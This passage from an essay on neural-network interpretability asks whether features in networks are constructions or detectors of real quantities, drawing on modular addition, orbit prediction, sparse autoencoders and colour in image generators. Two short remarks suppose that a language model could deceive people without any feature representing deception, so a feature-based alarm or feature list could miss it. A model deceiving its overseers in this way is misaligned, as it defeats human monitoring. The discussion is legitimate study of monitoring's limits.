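$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

This requires multiplication. The activations in the relevant layer fitted the products well, but the researchers did not explain how a layer that adds up its inputs and sets negative results to zero could multiply.

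Ziqian Zhong and colleagues proposed later in 2023 that some networks avoid this multiplication by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the average of the points for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling that angle gives 14, which is 2 o'clock. They called this method the "pizza" and the original one the "clock". The pizza's weakness is that the average of two opposite points is the center of the circle, which has no direction. The score for each frequency therefore shrinks by a factor of $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$, and other frequencies have to make up for it.

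The doubling still needed an explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found one in an integral. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a+b$ and $\gamma$ is the angle for $c$, then

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta-\gamma)$$

where ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. The left side contains only half the angle, which averaging provides, while the right side is the score the network needs. Each neuron handles one value of $\phi$ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. Adding up the neurons approximates the whole integral. Yip and colleagues confirmed the account in another 150 networks. He and colleagues describe something similar in their simpler network, where individual neurons give noisy answers and the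 noise cancels when the network combines them.

It is now doubtful that networks learn the clock at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The design expected to produce clocks and the one expected to produce pizzas both arranged their inputs as averaging predicts, and the researchers concluded that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, which counts a network scoring below 0.6 as a pizza. All the networks in that paper scored at least 0.976, so either some networks do learn clocks or the test is a poor one.

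McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of one procedure. Suppose a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities, and only the number 10 fits both. Each frequency similarly favors a group of possible answers, though with blurred edges, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score comfortably above the others grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

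These revisions kept the circles and the final scores but changed the account of the step between them. Researchers correctly identified the quantities the network had built, but took several more years to agree on how it combined them, even though the network was tiny and they could test it on every possible input.

### Predicting orbits without a force law

Arithmetic may be a poor test of the construction reading because it has no physical world to match. Planetary motion does. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go by fitting ellipses to their paths, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths by a force between the planet and the sun:

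$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further on new tasks, reasoning that how a model generalizes from a few examples shows what it relies on. In one test, they trained it on 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

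In a larger test, the model learned to predict the strength of the force from thousands of simulated systems. The researchers then used a program to search for a simple formula that fit its predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got a different formula each time. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance or on the other mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from every sample. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether models have progressed from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they ever could.

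Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed what the original researchers were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions, so the network had done part of the force calculation. After extra training like that in the original study, the correlation between the network's predictions and the true force was 0.05.

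Internò and colleagues blame the extra training data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could reduce its error on those data while losing information about speed and distance. This explains the failure on our own solar system better than the failure in the larger test, where the stars' masses varied. Their result casts doubt on the claim that the network had no information about force in the first place, but a successful probe doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits.

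The other reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests what the network might have used instead. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. The researchers gave a new network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training to make its predictions more stable. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

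| Positions visible | Ellipse measurements (variation a probe explained) | Force (variation a probe explained) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 99.8 percent | about 90 percent |
| 2 | about 90 percent | about 99.9 percent |

Given a long history of a planet's positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Given only two positions, it can do little but work from the planet's current location and velocity, which are all that Newton's law requires. The networks with a long history made better predictions, apparently because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Liu's *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* concludes that "world models are not unique" when the task is narrow.

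This result partly supports the construction reading, because the network represented different quantities for the same planets depending on which were useful to it. But the length of an ellipse and the strength of a force are both external quantities. The evidence also comes only from probes, without interventions.

Vafa and colleagues studied networks trained on the board game Othello that nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained them further to reproduce the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The networks seemed to group together boards with the same legal moves. This grouping makes sense for a network trained to predict the next move, although a player would want to know where all the pieces were.

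### Image patterns that people overlook

Changes too small for people to notice can fool image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that this happens because the classifiers rely on patterns that really predict the labels. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and $f(x)$ is some measurement of an image $x$, adjusted to average zero. The measurement is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. A useful measurement is *non-robust* if it stops being useful when someone makes the most damaging small change to each image.

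To test the idea, the researchers changed photographs slightly so that a trained classifier would misclassify them. For example, it might classify a picture of a dog as a cat, even though the picture still looked like a dog to any person. The researchers labeled each picture with the wrong class and trained a new network on these pictures. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person. Yet the new network correctly classified 63 percent of ordinary photographs from a standard set of ten classes, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95 percent for a network trained normally.

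In a stricter version, the researchers always moved the label to the next class, so every dog might be labeled a frog. A network that learned from the visible animal would then consistently mislabel ordinary photographs. The new network still labeled 44 percent of them correctly, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered images.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are real regularities that science could study or artifacts of the way networks process images. A pattern can be both. Lens flare, for example, is an artifact because the bright streak in the photograph was not in the scene, but it comes from real light passing through the lens, and someone who understands how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner thought it would be a mistake to discard such patterns, or to trust them before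 anyone had a theory of how they arise.

Later findings are mixed. In a published discussion of the original study, Preetum Nakkiran constructed small changes that fooled a classifier but taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images, so at least some of these failures are just errors. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust patterns helped much less when networks learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. They concluded that the patterns were more like shortcuts for one kind of training than generally useful features. People may also perceive these patterns to some degree. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two subtly altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the copy altered toward "cat" more often than chance.

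The patterns work on new photographs and in new networks, so they are real regularities in sets of labeled photographs, but it is much less clear that they are properties of cats and dogs.

### Whether every construction tracks something

The main objection to the construction reading is that a network's activations depend on its input. Even an odd feature therefore carries information about something, so perhaps it is a detector. For example, frequency 14 in the addition network gives a number's position on a particular circle, and the Othello networks respond to which moves are legal. Color physicalists accept a similar result when they identify red with a type of reflectance that matters only to creatures with eyes like ours.

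A loop counter would be an exception to the detector reading. Suppose a network repeats a calculation across its layers, and one direction records how many repetitions it has completed. At any given layer, the value along that direction is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. It would instead track a stage of the network's own processing, which the network might need in order to stop after the right number of repetitions.

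For features that do vary with the input, the objection doesn't establish enough. By the same reasoning, a unit that fires at dogs and foggy foxes detects dogs-or-foggy-foxes. If such properties always qualify, no evidence could count against calling a unit a detector. A reasonable requirement is that someone can state the property without consulting the network, then use it to predict how the feature will respond to new inputs. The feature's role in the network should also depend on that property.

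The addition network meets this standard easily. The formula for frequency 14 gives a definite value for every number, whether or not anyone has built a network, and removing the five frequencies destroys the network's performance. The network meets the standard better than color physicalism does, because physicalists have not been able to say which type of reflectance a particular shade is. Which frequencies the network uses depends on its random starting weights, just as the choice of reflectance type depends on human eyes, but neither choice creates the property.

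Legal moves in Othello are also a property that anyone can work out from the rules. But the evidence concerns how the networks generalize and does not identify an internal state that represents legal moves. The five force formulas are weaker candidates because the formula changes from one sample to the next, so there is no single property the model could be tracking. Non-robust image patterns are harder to classify because they predict labels in new images, but so far people have found them mainly by using networks and cannot describe most of them in other terms.

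A feature can be a useful construction and also track a real-world quantity, because construction explains why the network has the feature, while tracking is a relation between the feature and something else. Some constructions are useful without tracking anything external. A loop counter is one example, and Akins argues that the senses may also produce signals that serve a need without reporting any external property. The construction view is stronger as an explanation of which quantities a network ends up with than as a claim that those quantities match nothing in the world.

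Even a feature that tracks a real quantity may do so only within a narrow range of conditions. A planet orbiting a single star follows an ellipse with a definite long axis, and a network can predict the planet's path well by tracking that axis. If a second massive star passes nearby, the path is no longer an ellipse and has no long axis, but a force still acts on the planet. A network trained only on single-star orbits would not have needed to learn this force, because the ellipse was enough to predict those orbits.

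## The case that many reported features are neither

A feature for the long axis of an orbit would at least track a real quantity, but the case for many reported features is weaker. Some may be products of the method researchers used to find them. Others may belong to the network without representing anything definite. These doubts are separate, so ruling out one for a given feature does not rule out the other.

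The doubts about method mainly concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and their learned lists of directions.

### Two runs of the same method

Training an SAE gradually adjusts values that start out random. If the SAE only uncovers features that were already in the network, different starting values should lead to much the same list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the starting values.

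An SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so they first paired the features from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A pair counted as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine that high is unlikely to arise by chance.

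Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 features, on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two runs with about 33,000 features shared 42 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement improved with longer training but got worse when the SAEs had more features.

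Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10. So a clear label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features that a model truly uses.

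The disagreement also depends on the type of SAE. The original design penalizes the amounts, while TopK, a popular newer design, keeps the $k$ largest for each input and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found the original design more consistent from run to run.

But a consistent method can still be wrong. An SAE with the original penalty could find the same four features every time, one each for red cups, blue cups, red plates and blue plates, even if the network's later layers use color and shape separately.

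### Shared regions with different axes

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply on this point in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one. On average, a feature had a match in 75 percent of them. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, while about 10 percent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent. This is more encouraging than the result for Llama, although these SAEs had only 16,384 features each.

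The unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed features from an SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing stable features worsened them far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of the labels for stable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

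Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they tended to occupy the same *subspace* in every run. A subspace is a flat region of activation space, such as a plane within three dimensions. Two people can describe positions on the same floor using different axes, one measuring along the walls and the other along the diagonals. Similarly, a vision scientist can describe a hue by its place on the cone-opponent axes or by its proportions of the four unique hues.

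Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause this instability by making artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of these pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the 20 originals poorly.

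The shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupied roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. We learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies in a region that large. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable features are just noise.

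### Curves in pieces

SAEs can also describe the same activations differently when those activations lie on a curve or other manifold. Suppose a network arranges the months in a circle, 30 degrees apart. An SAE could rebuild the whole circle from three directions that point at January, May and September, because every other month lies between two of them. It could do the same with March, July and November. Each direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine of at most 0.5, so the two SAEs would share no features. The first would have a feature that is active from October to April, and the second would have one that is active from April to October. Someone might label these features "winter" and "summer", which would leave out the fact that the network arranges the months in a cycle.

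In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs divide curves in much this way in Llama 3.1 8B. They first checked that the model's behavior depended on such curves. For example, moving the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly. They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer.

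Ideally, an SAE would represent each curve with a small, fixed group of features, just enough to span the curve's dimensions. The SAEs instead spread each curve over more features, many of which covered only a stretch of it, with overlaps between stretches. On the curve for years, some features were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that seed dependence is to be expected if different runs can divide the same curve in different, equally valid ways.

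When an SAE splits a curve into many features, their labels can hide the curve altogether. Goodfire found that a language model arranges words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end, through near-rhymes such as "car", to "wire" at the other. An SAE split this curve into 23 features, with labels that include words beginning with "Hor", terms for statistical correlation, names connected with Norway, human evolution, the sides of triangles and the tags in XML files.

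Seventeen of the 23 labels involve words or fragments spelled with "or", so a reader of the whole list might suspect a connection. But hardly any of the labels suggest sound, and XML tags have no obvious link to rhyme. Each label could accurately summarize the text that most strongly activates its feature and still miss what the features represent together.

Researchers can sometimes recover a quantity by grouping the features that each represent part of it. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that were active together more or less often than their individual rates of activity would predict. This recovered groups for temperature and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, representing the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions worked less well, because features for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

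Bhalla and colleagues consider the grouping unreliable because some features respond to several things. Even so, the SAE preserved the curve, and it would be a mistake to read its features one at a time. The evidence for the rhyme arrangement is weaker than the evidence for the days-of-the-week arrangement, because Goodfire presents no intervention to show that the model uses it.

### A few enormous activations

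Interventions usually provide better evidence than labels, but interventions on an SAE's features can mislead. Many language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values can put up to 99.9 percent of the variation in a layer's activations along a single direction.

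An SAE can rebuild this one large component in many ways. Suppose its value is 10 and it lies along the first of three dimensions. A single feature pointing along that dimension could supply it, and so could a pair of features:

$$8.33\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 8.33\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) \approx (10,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Another run might use the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Each direction in one pair has a cosine of 0.36 with each direction in the other, so the two runs would have no feature in common. The original SAE penalty is lower for the single feature, because its amount is 10 while the amounts for a pair add up to 16.67. TopK limits how many features are active but does not penalize their amounts, so it does not favor the single feature.

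Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions become. Removing the first feature in the equation leaves only the second feature's contribution, (5, −6.67, 0), so half of the original component is missing and nothing cancels the sideways part. Delisle and Tan tested these two effects separately for the 50 most important features in four models. The sideways part alone accounted for 88 to 100 percent of the damage. These features seemed important largely because of how the SAE happened to divide up the signal.

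In GPT-2, an average of 47 out of the 50 most important features had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 out of 50 randomly chosen features. The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96 percent of the total variation but missed 33 percent of the variation outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan's fairly simple remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 4 to 39.5 percent of the top 50 features reappeared in another run before this change, and 73 to 99.5 percent did after it. The new top features were also better for controlling behavior. In one model, Pythia-1.4B, editing five of them switched its preference between "is" and "are" as intended in 37.5 percent of tests, whereas editing features from the original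 ranking never did.

Runs still shared only 44 to 68 percent of their features across the full lists. Massive activations explain why the features that seemed most important were so unreliable, but most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes.

### Random baselines and random networks

If an SAE has learned a network's real features, it should do much better than one that has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held one part at or near its random starting values. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and got these scores on four common tests:

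| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the features' labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the label test, a language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. Half of the passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5.

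The baselines were less random than they may sound. In the version that came closest overall, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from where it started (a cosine of at least 0.8), and the part of the SAE that computes the amounts was trained normally. With the directions fixed completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6.

But fixed random directions did about as well as trained ones at detecting a concept from a single feature. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will probably line up with any concept by chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that the tests are too easy than that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of evaluation methods.

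They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they made in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct number of features to look for. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though these SAEs accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs 7 to 9 percent.

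An SAE can evidently find the true features under favorable conditions. But its reconstruction score would not show whether it had, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check against.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

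The control suggests an explanation. A random network still passes along information about which token it received, as long as the token's vector stays the same. A feature active only for the word "salt" is easy to label, and it does vary with something in the input. But the random network has not learned to use that feature, so the feature covaries with the word without tracking it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. The average label score doesn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is at least as easy to describe as one for an abstract idea.

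Comparing separate SAE runs distinguishes trained from random models more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized copy of GPT-2, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, although some features still had labels with high scores. This weakens the skeptical case against stable features in trained models, but an SAE might still consistently find the wrong units.

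Features can be useful for sorting inputs even if they are not the network's own units. One of the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had a feature for expressions about future events and deadlines, which someone could use to find passages about deadlines. That usefulness doesn't show that the language model uses the same category to process the text.

### Meaning as use

Even if better methods find exactly the units a network uses, those units could still lack fixed content. One argument for this adapts the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use in the language. On this view, a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Researchers usually label a feature from the text that activates it most strongly, so the label leaves out how later layers use the feature.

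For example, a feature might help a language model choose "are" after "the keys that the man lost" by marking the subject as plural. The passages that activate it most strongly might all be about household objects. Both descriptions would be true, but neither would capture what the feature means in every context.

The inputs that activate a feature also matter. A feature that is active whenever a model processes Arabic text might respond only to the letters, or to the vocabulary and grammar too. Persian uses nearly the same letters, so a researcher could tell the difference by giving the model Persian text. Without a test like this, the label "Arabic" leaves open whether the feature represents a script or a language.

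Features can also overlap. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that standard SAEs don't limit how similar their features can be, so two features can each have a sensible label without being clearly distinct. The paper reports difficulty telling features on similar themes apart in Llama 3.1. It also found that the effect of artificially strengthening a feature depended on the layer, the amount and the context.

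However, content can depend on use and still be definite. The word "bank" has different meanings in different sentences but a definite one in each. Harding's account of representation ties content to a task, and Landau and Keren's ties it to a function. On either account, the feature in the sentence about keys could represent a plural subject, and a researcher could check this by changing the feature and seeing whether the model switches to "is".

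The argument counts more strongly against the idea that one label applies everywhere. This is a serious problem for an alarm based on a "deception" feature, because the alarm has to work in conversations that nobody has examined.

### Knowledge without a feature

A network may also have knowledge that none of its features represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" contrasts explicit representations, such as a rule written into a program, with *tacit* ones, which consist only in how a system is disposed to behave.

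Some knowledge apparently has to be tacit. Suppose a chess program contains a written rule for how knights move. Some part of the program has to apply that rule, and if it does so by using another written rule, something has to apply that one too. Eventually some part must move knights correctly without using a written rule. The small networks that learned modular addition seem to contain both explicit and tacit knowledge. Their activations represent each number as a position on a circle, while their weights contain the procedure for combining two positions.

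Reasons can also be tacit. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, gets much of its strength from searching possible continuations of a game. Its preference for one move over another may come from the search as a whole, with no internal state that represents the reason.

Tacit knowledge creates a problem for the proposal to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model could similarly deceive people without representing deception, a complete list of its features would not reveal the danger. This is a reason to think a list of features can leave things out, but not a reason to doubt the features on it.

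### Features and the meanings of words

*Holism* about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words in the language. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words as positions in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. SAE features suggest an alternative in which meanings are built from basic parts. "King", for instance, might combine features for masculine, royal and leader. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers whether these features refute holism.

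Grindrod argues by analogy that an SAE's ability to rebuild activations by adding features together does not show that the features are parts of meanings. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many of the strips would be identical, and they could use the strips to rebuild the words. But the strips would depend on the font and the positions of the letters, and would reveal nothing about meaning.

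The features that SAEs find do not look much like basic parts either. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about the narrator's mood turning grim. Four features in a small SAE are noticeably active on the word. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that often come before "me" or "myself", and one to verbs involving the body. The first alone supplies most of the word's meaning. Other features in Grindrod's samples respond to roofs, air conditioning and aviation regulations. An SAE may even learn a category such as women's names except "Lily" if a separate feature already responds to that name.

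An older objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If color is one part of the meaning of "red", we should be able to say what is left without it. Whatever is left must still pick out red things and nothing else, so the color part seems unnecessary.

Grindrod concludes that holism can accommodate SAE features by treating them as additional units with similarity relations to words and to one another. This works only if the features are countable, but there is always a third direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a direction halfway between a feature for salt and a feature for air conditioning to be meaningful.

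That seems right for salt and air conditioning, but it is less convincing for quantities that lie on curves. A point between two temperatures is another temperature, just as orange lies between red and yellow. Grindrod accepts that some meanings may be continuous, and the curves in Llama suggest that such meanings are not rare.

If holism is true of language models, a label for a single feature leaves out some of what gives the feature its content. That content could still be definite, since a feature can have a definite place in a network of relations. Holism is also a view about language, so it may not apply to image classifiers. A researcher can draw a curve and watch a curve detector respond without knowing how that neuron relates to the others.

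### Features that do not depend on an SAE

Seed dependence between SAEs has no bearing on the findings about curve detectors or the frequencies in the addition network. The curve detectors are single neurons, so no SAE could have produced them. Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies by analyzing the network's weights and activations directly.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more revealing because researchers did use a tool similar to an SAE in discovering it. Another run of that tool might have divided the curve for the count into features at different places. But the researchers also tested the count with a probe and by intervening on the whole curve, and those results do not depend on where the tool divided it. For most of the millions of other features that SAEs have produced, the only evidence of what they represent is an automatic label based on the text that activates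 them.

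## What color representations in artificial networks match

Researchers can check a network's color representations against several independent standards, whereas an automatic label gives them little to check. The network's color dimensions might match the reflectances of surfaces. They might match human color appearance, which researchers measure by asking people to name colors or say which ones look alike. Or they might match the format of the input, usually a red, a green and a blue number for each pixel.

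A network's color representations can be compared with pixel values, surface reflectance, or how colors look to people, and these can differ. An orange lamp changes a gray wall's pixel values in a photograph, but the wall still looks much the same to people in the room. Metameric surfaces look the same under a given light but have different reflectances. Most studies of color in networks use only one of these standards, so the choice affects what their results show.

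### Color inside image generators

Many image generators work on a small grid of numbers instead of on pixels. An *autoencoder* compresses images into this grid, and its decoder turns the generator's output back into pixels. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) studied the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They gave it 400 single-color images and averaged the activations across each image. Three components accounted for 100 percent of the variance in these averages. One ran from dark to light, and the other two formed a hue circle, with gray at the center and the most saturated colors at the edge. This layout is much like HSL, a common way of specifying colors by hue, saturation and lightness. Three other autoencoders had similar layouts.

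Pach and colleagues then used the layout to change the colors of generated images. FLUX.1 turns random noise into a picture over 50 steps. In the early steps, no part of the picture has a settled color, so the researchers shifted every part by the same amount toward the color they wanted. In the late steps, the differences between parts matter, so they rotated the activations around the gray axis to change hue, moved them toward the axis to change saturation, and moved them along it to change lightness. In between, they blended the two methods. With a tool that outlines objects, they could recolor only one object.

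The interventions show that the rest of the system uses these dimensions, but not which standard the dimensions match. The decoder produces pixels, so editing any accurate code for pixel colors would change the picture.

The layout itself is weaker evidence than it looks. An image filled with one color can vary in only three ways, namely its red, green and blue values. This does not guarantee three components. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku varies in only one way, yet its curve takes up six dimensions. So the result does show that the autoencoder encodes plain colors almost without bending them. But an autoencoder that simply copied the pixel values would pass the same test, and HSL is itself a rearrangement of those values. If $R$, $G$ and $B$ run from 0 to 1, their average gives a light-dark axis, and two more coordinates give a hue plane:

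$$x = R - \frac{G+B}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(G-B)$$

Pure red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta form a ring around gray, with 60 degrees between neighbors. Red is at (1, 0), yellow at (0.5, 0.87), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and cyan at (−1, 0). For colors spread evenly over hue, saturation and brightness, the largest principal component of the raw pixel values is the light-dark axis, which accounts for about 73 percent of the variance. The other two components form the plane that contains the ring, so this layout could appear without any learning.

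*Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) proposes that studies comparing networks with brains also run the comparison on a model that consists only of a hue angle. This control is useful because, if the hue angle scores as well as the network, the network's score is weak evidence that it processes color as people do.

Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, encoded photographs instead of plain colors, added a constant to one channel of the grid and decoded the results. Small changes altered a picture's color without changing its content, while larger ones also disturbed edges and textures. The channels evidently carry shape as well as color, which plain images cannot show because they contain no shapes. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) had described a simpler arrangement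 in an older generator, with intensity mainly in two channels and hue in the other two.

Santamaria and colleagues also estimated which patterns in small patches of photographs affect each encoder most strongly. In all five generators they examined, the strongest patterns included gray ones and others that varied along two pairs of opposite colors. When they trained autoencoders with only three channels, one channel controlled brightness and the other two opposite colors. This is better evidence that the networks reorganize color, because simply copying the input would give no reason to expect these axes rather than red, green and blue. The researchers attribute the axes to the statistics of natural images.

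Their method for editing colors is less informative about the number of dimensions. They measured how each channel changed an object's position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space designed so that equal distances look roughly equal to people. Because each measurement has only three coordinates, the method can find at most three independent directions, regardless of how the network represents color. The directions still work well for steering. On a test of generating exact colors from numerical codes, FLUX was right 5.86 percent of the time on one set of colors. Its accuracy rose to 81.2 percent when Santamaria and colleagues replaced each code with a color name and steered the result.

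### The human eye in the input

Pixel formats already reflect human vision. Cameras and screens use three numbers per pixel because most people have three types of cone. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell asked people to adjust a mixture of colored lights until it matched another light, and most people needed three lights. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (Kotani and Ng, 2025) notes that this kind of experiment is still the basis of color reproduction.

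In the earlier four-wavelength example, if a camera copied the human eye perfectly, no network trained on its pictures could distinguish surfaces A and B under an even light. A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands of wavelengths, and *Color Constancy in Hyperspectral Imaging via Reduced Spectral Spaces* (2026) points out that its images contain much more information about both reflectance and illumination. If a network trained on ordinary photographs has three color dimensions, that number may come from the camera.

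Kotani and Ng tested where the number of color dimensions comes from by simulating an eye. They passed hyperspectral photographs through a model retina that made small movements, which produced a stream of nerve signals. Each cone's signal was a single number that didn't indicate the cone's type. A second model, standing in for the visual cortex, had to predict the next signals from the current ones. It turned the signals into an internal picture, shifted the picture to allow for the eye's movement, and turned it back into signals. Each point in the picture was a vector with many entries, so the model could use more than three color dimensions. The eye's movements bring the same part of a scene onto different cones, so predicting well requires working out which cones are of the same type.

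The researchers then gave the model Maxwell's test. Models with one to four types of cone needed as many adjustable lights as they had cone types to match any other light. A version with three types of cone but no learning had only one dimension of color. When the researchers added a third type of cone to a trained two-cone model and continued training it, the model gained a third dimension, as the monkeys did when they received a gene for a third pigment.

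The scenes contained far more than four wavelengths, so the number of dimensions came from the eye, not the world. However, Kotani and Ng built a lot into their model, including adjustable guesses about each cone's position, type and connections to its neighbors, and a more general network might not produce the same result. They also left color constancy and the uneven spacing of perceived colors for later work.

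### Human color categories

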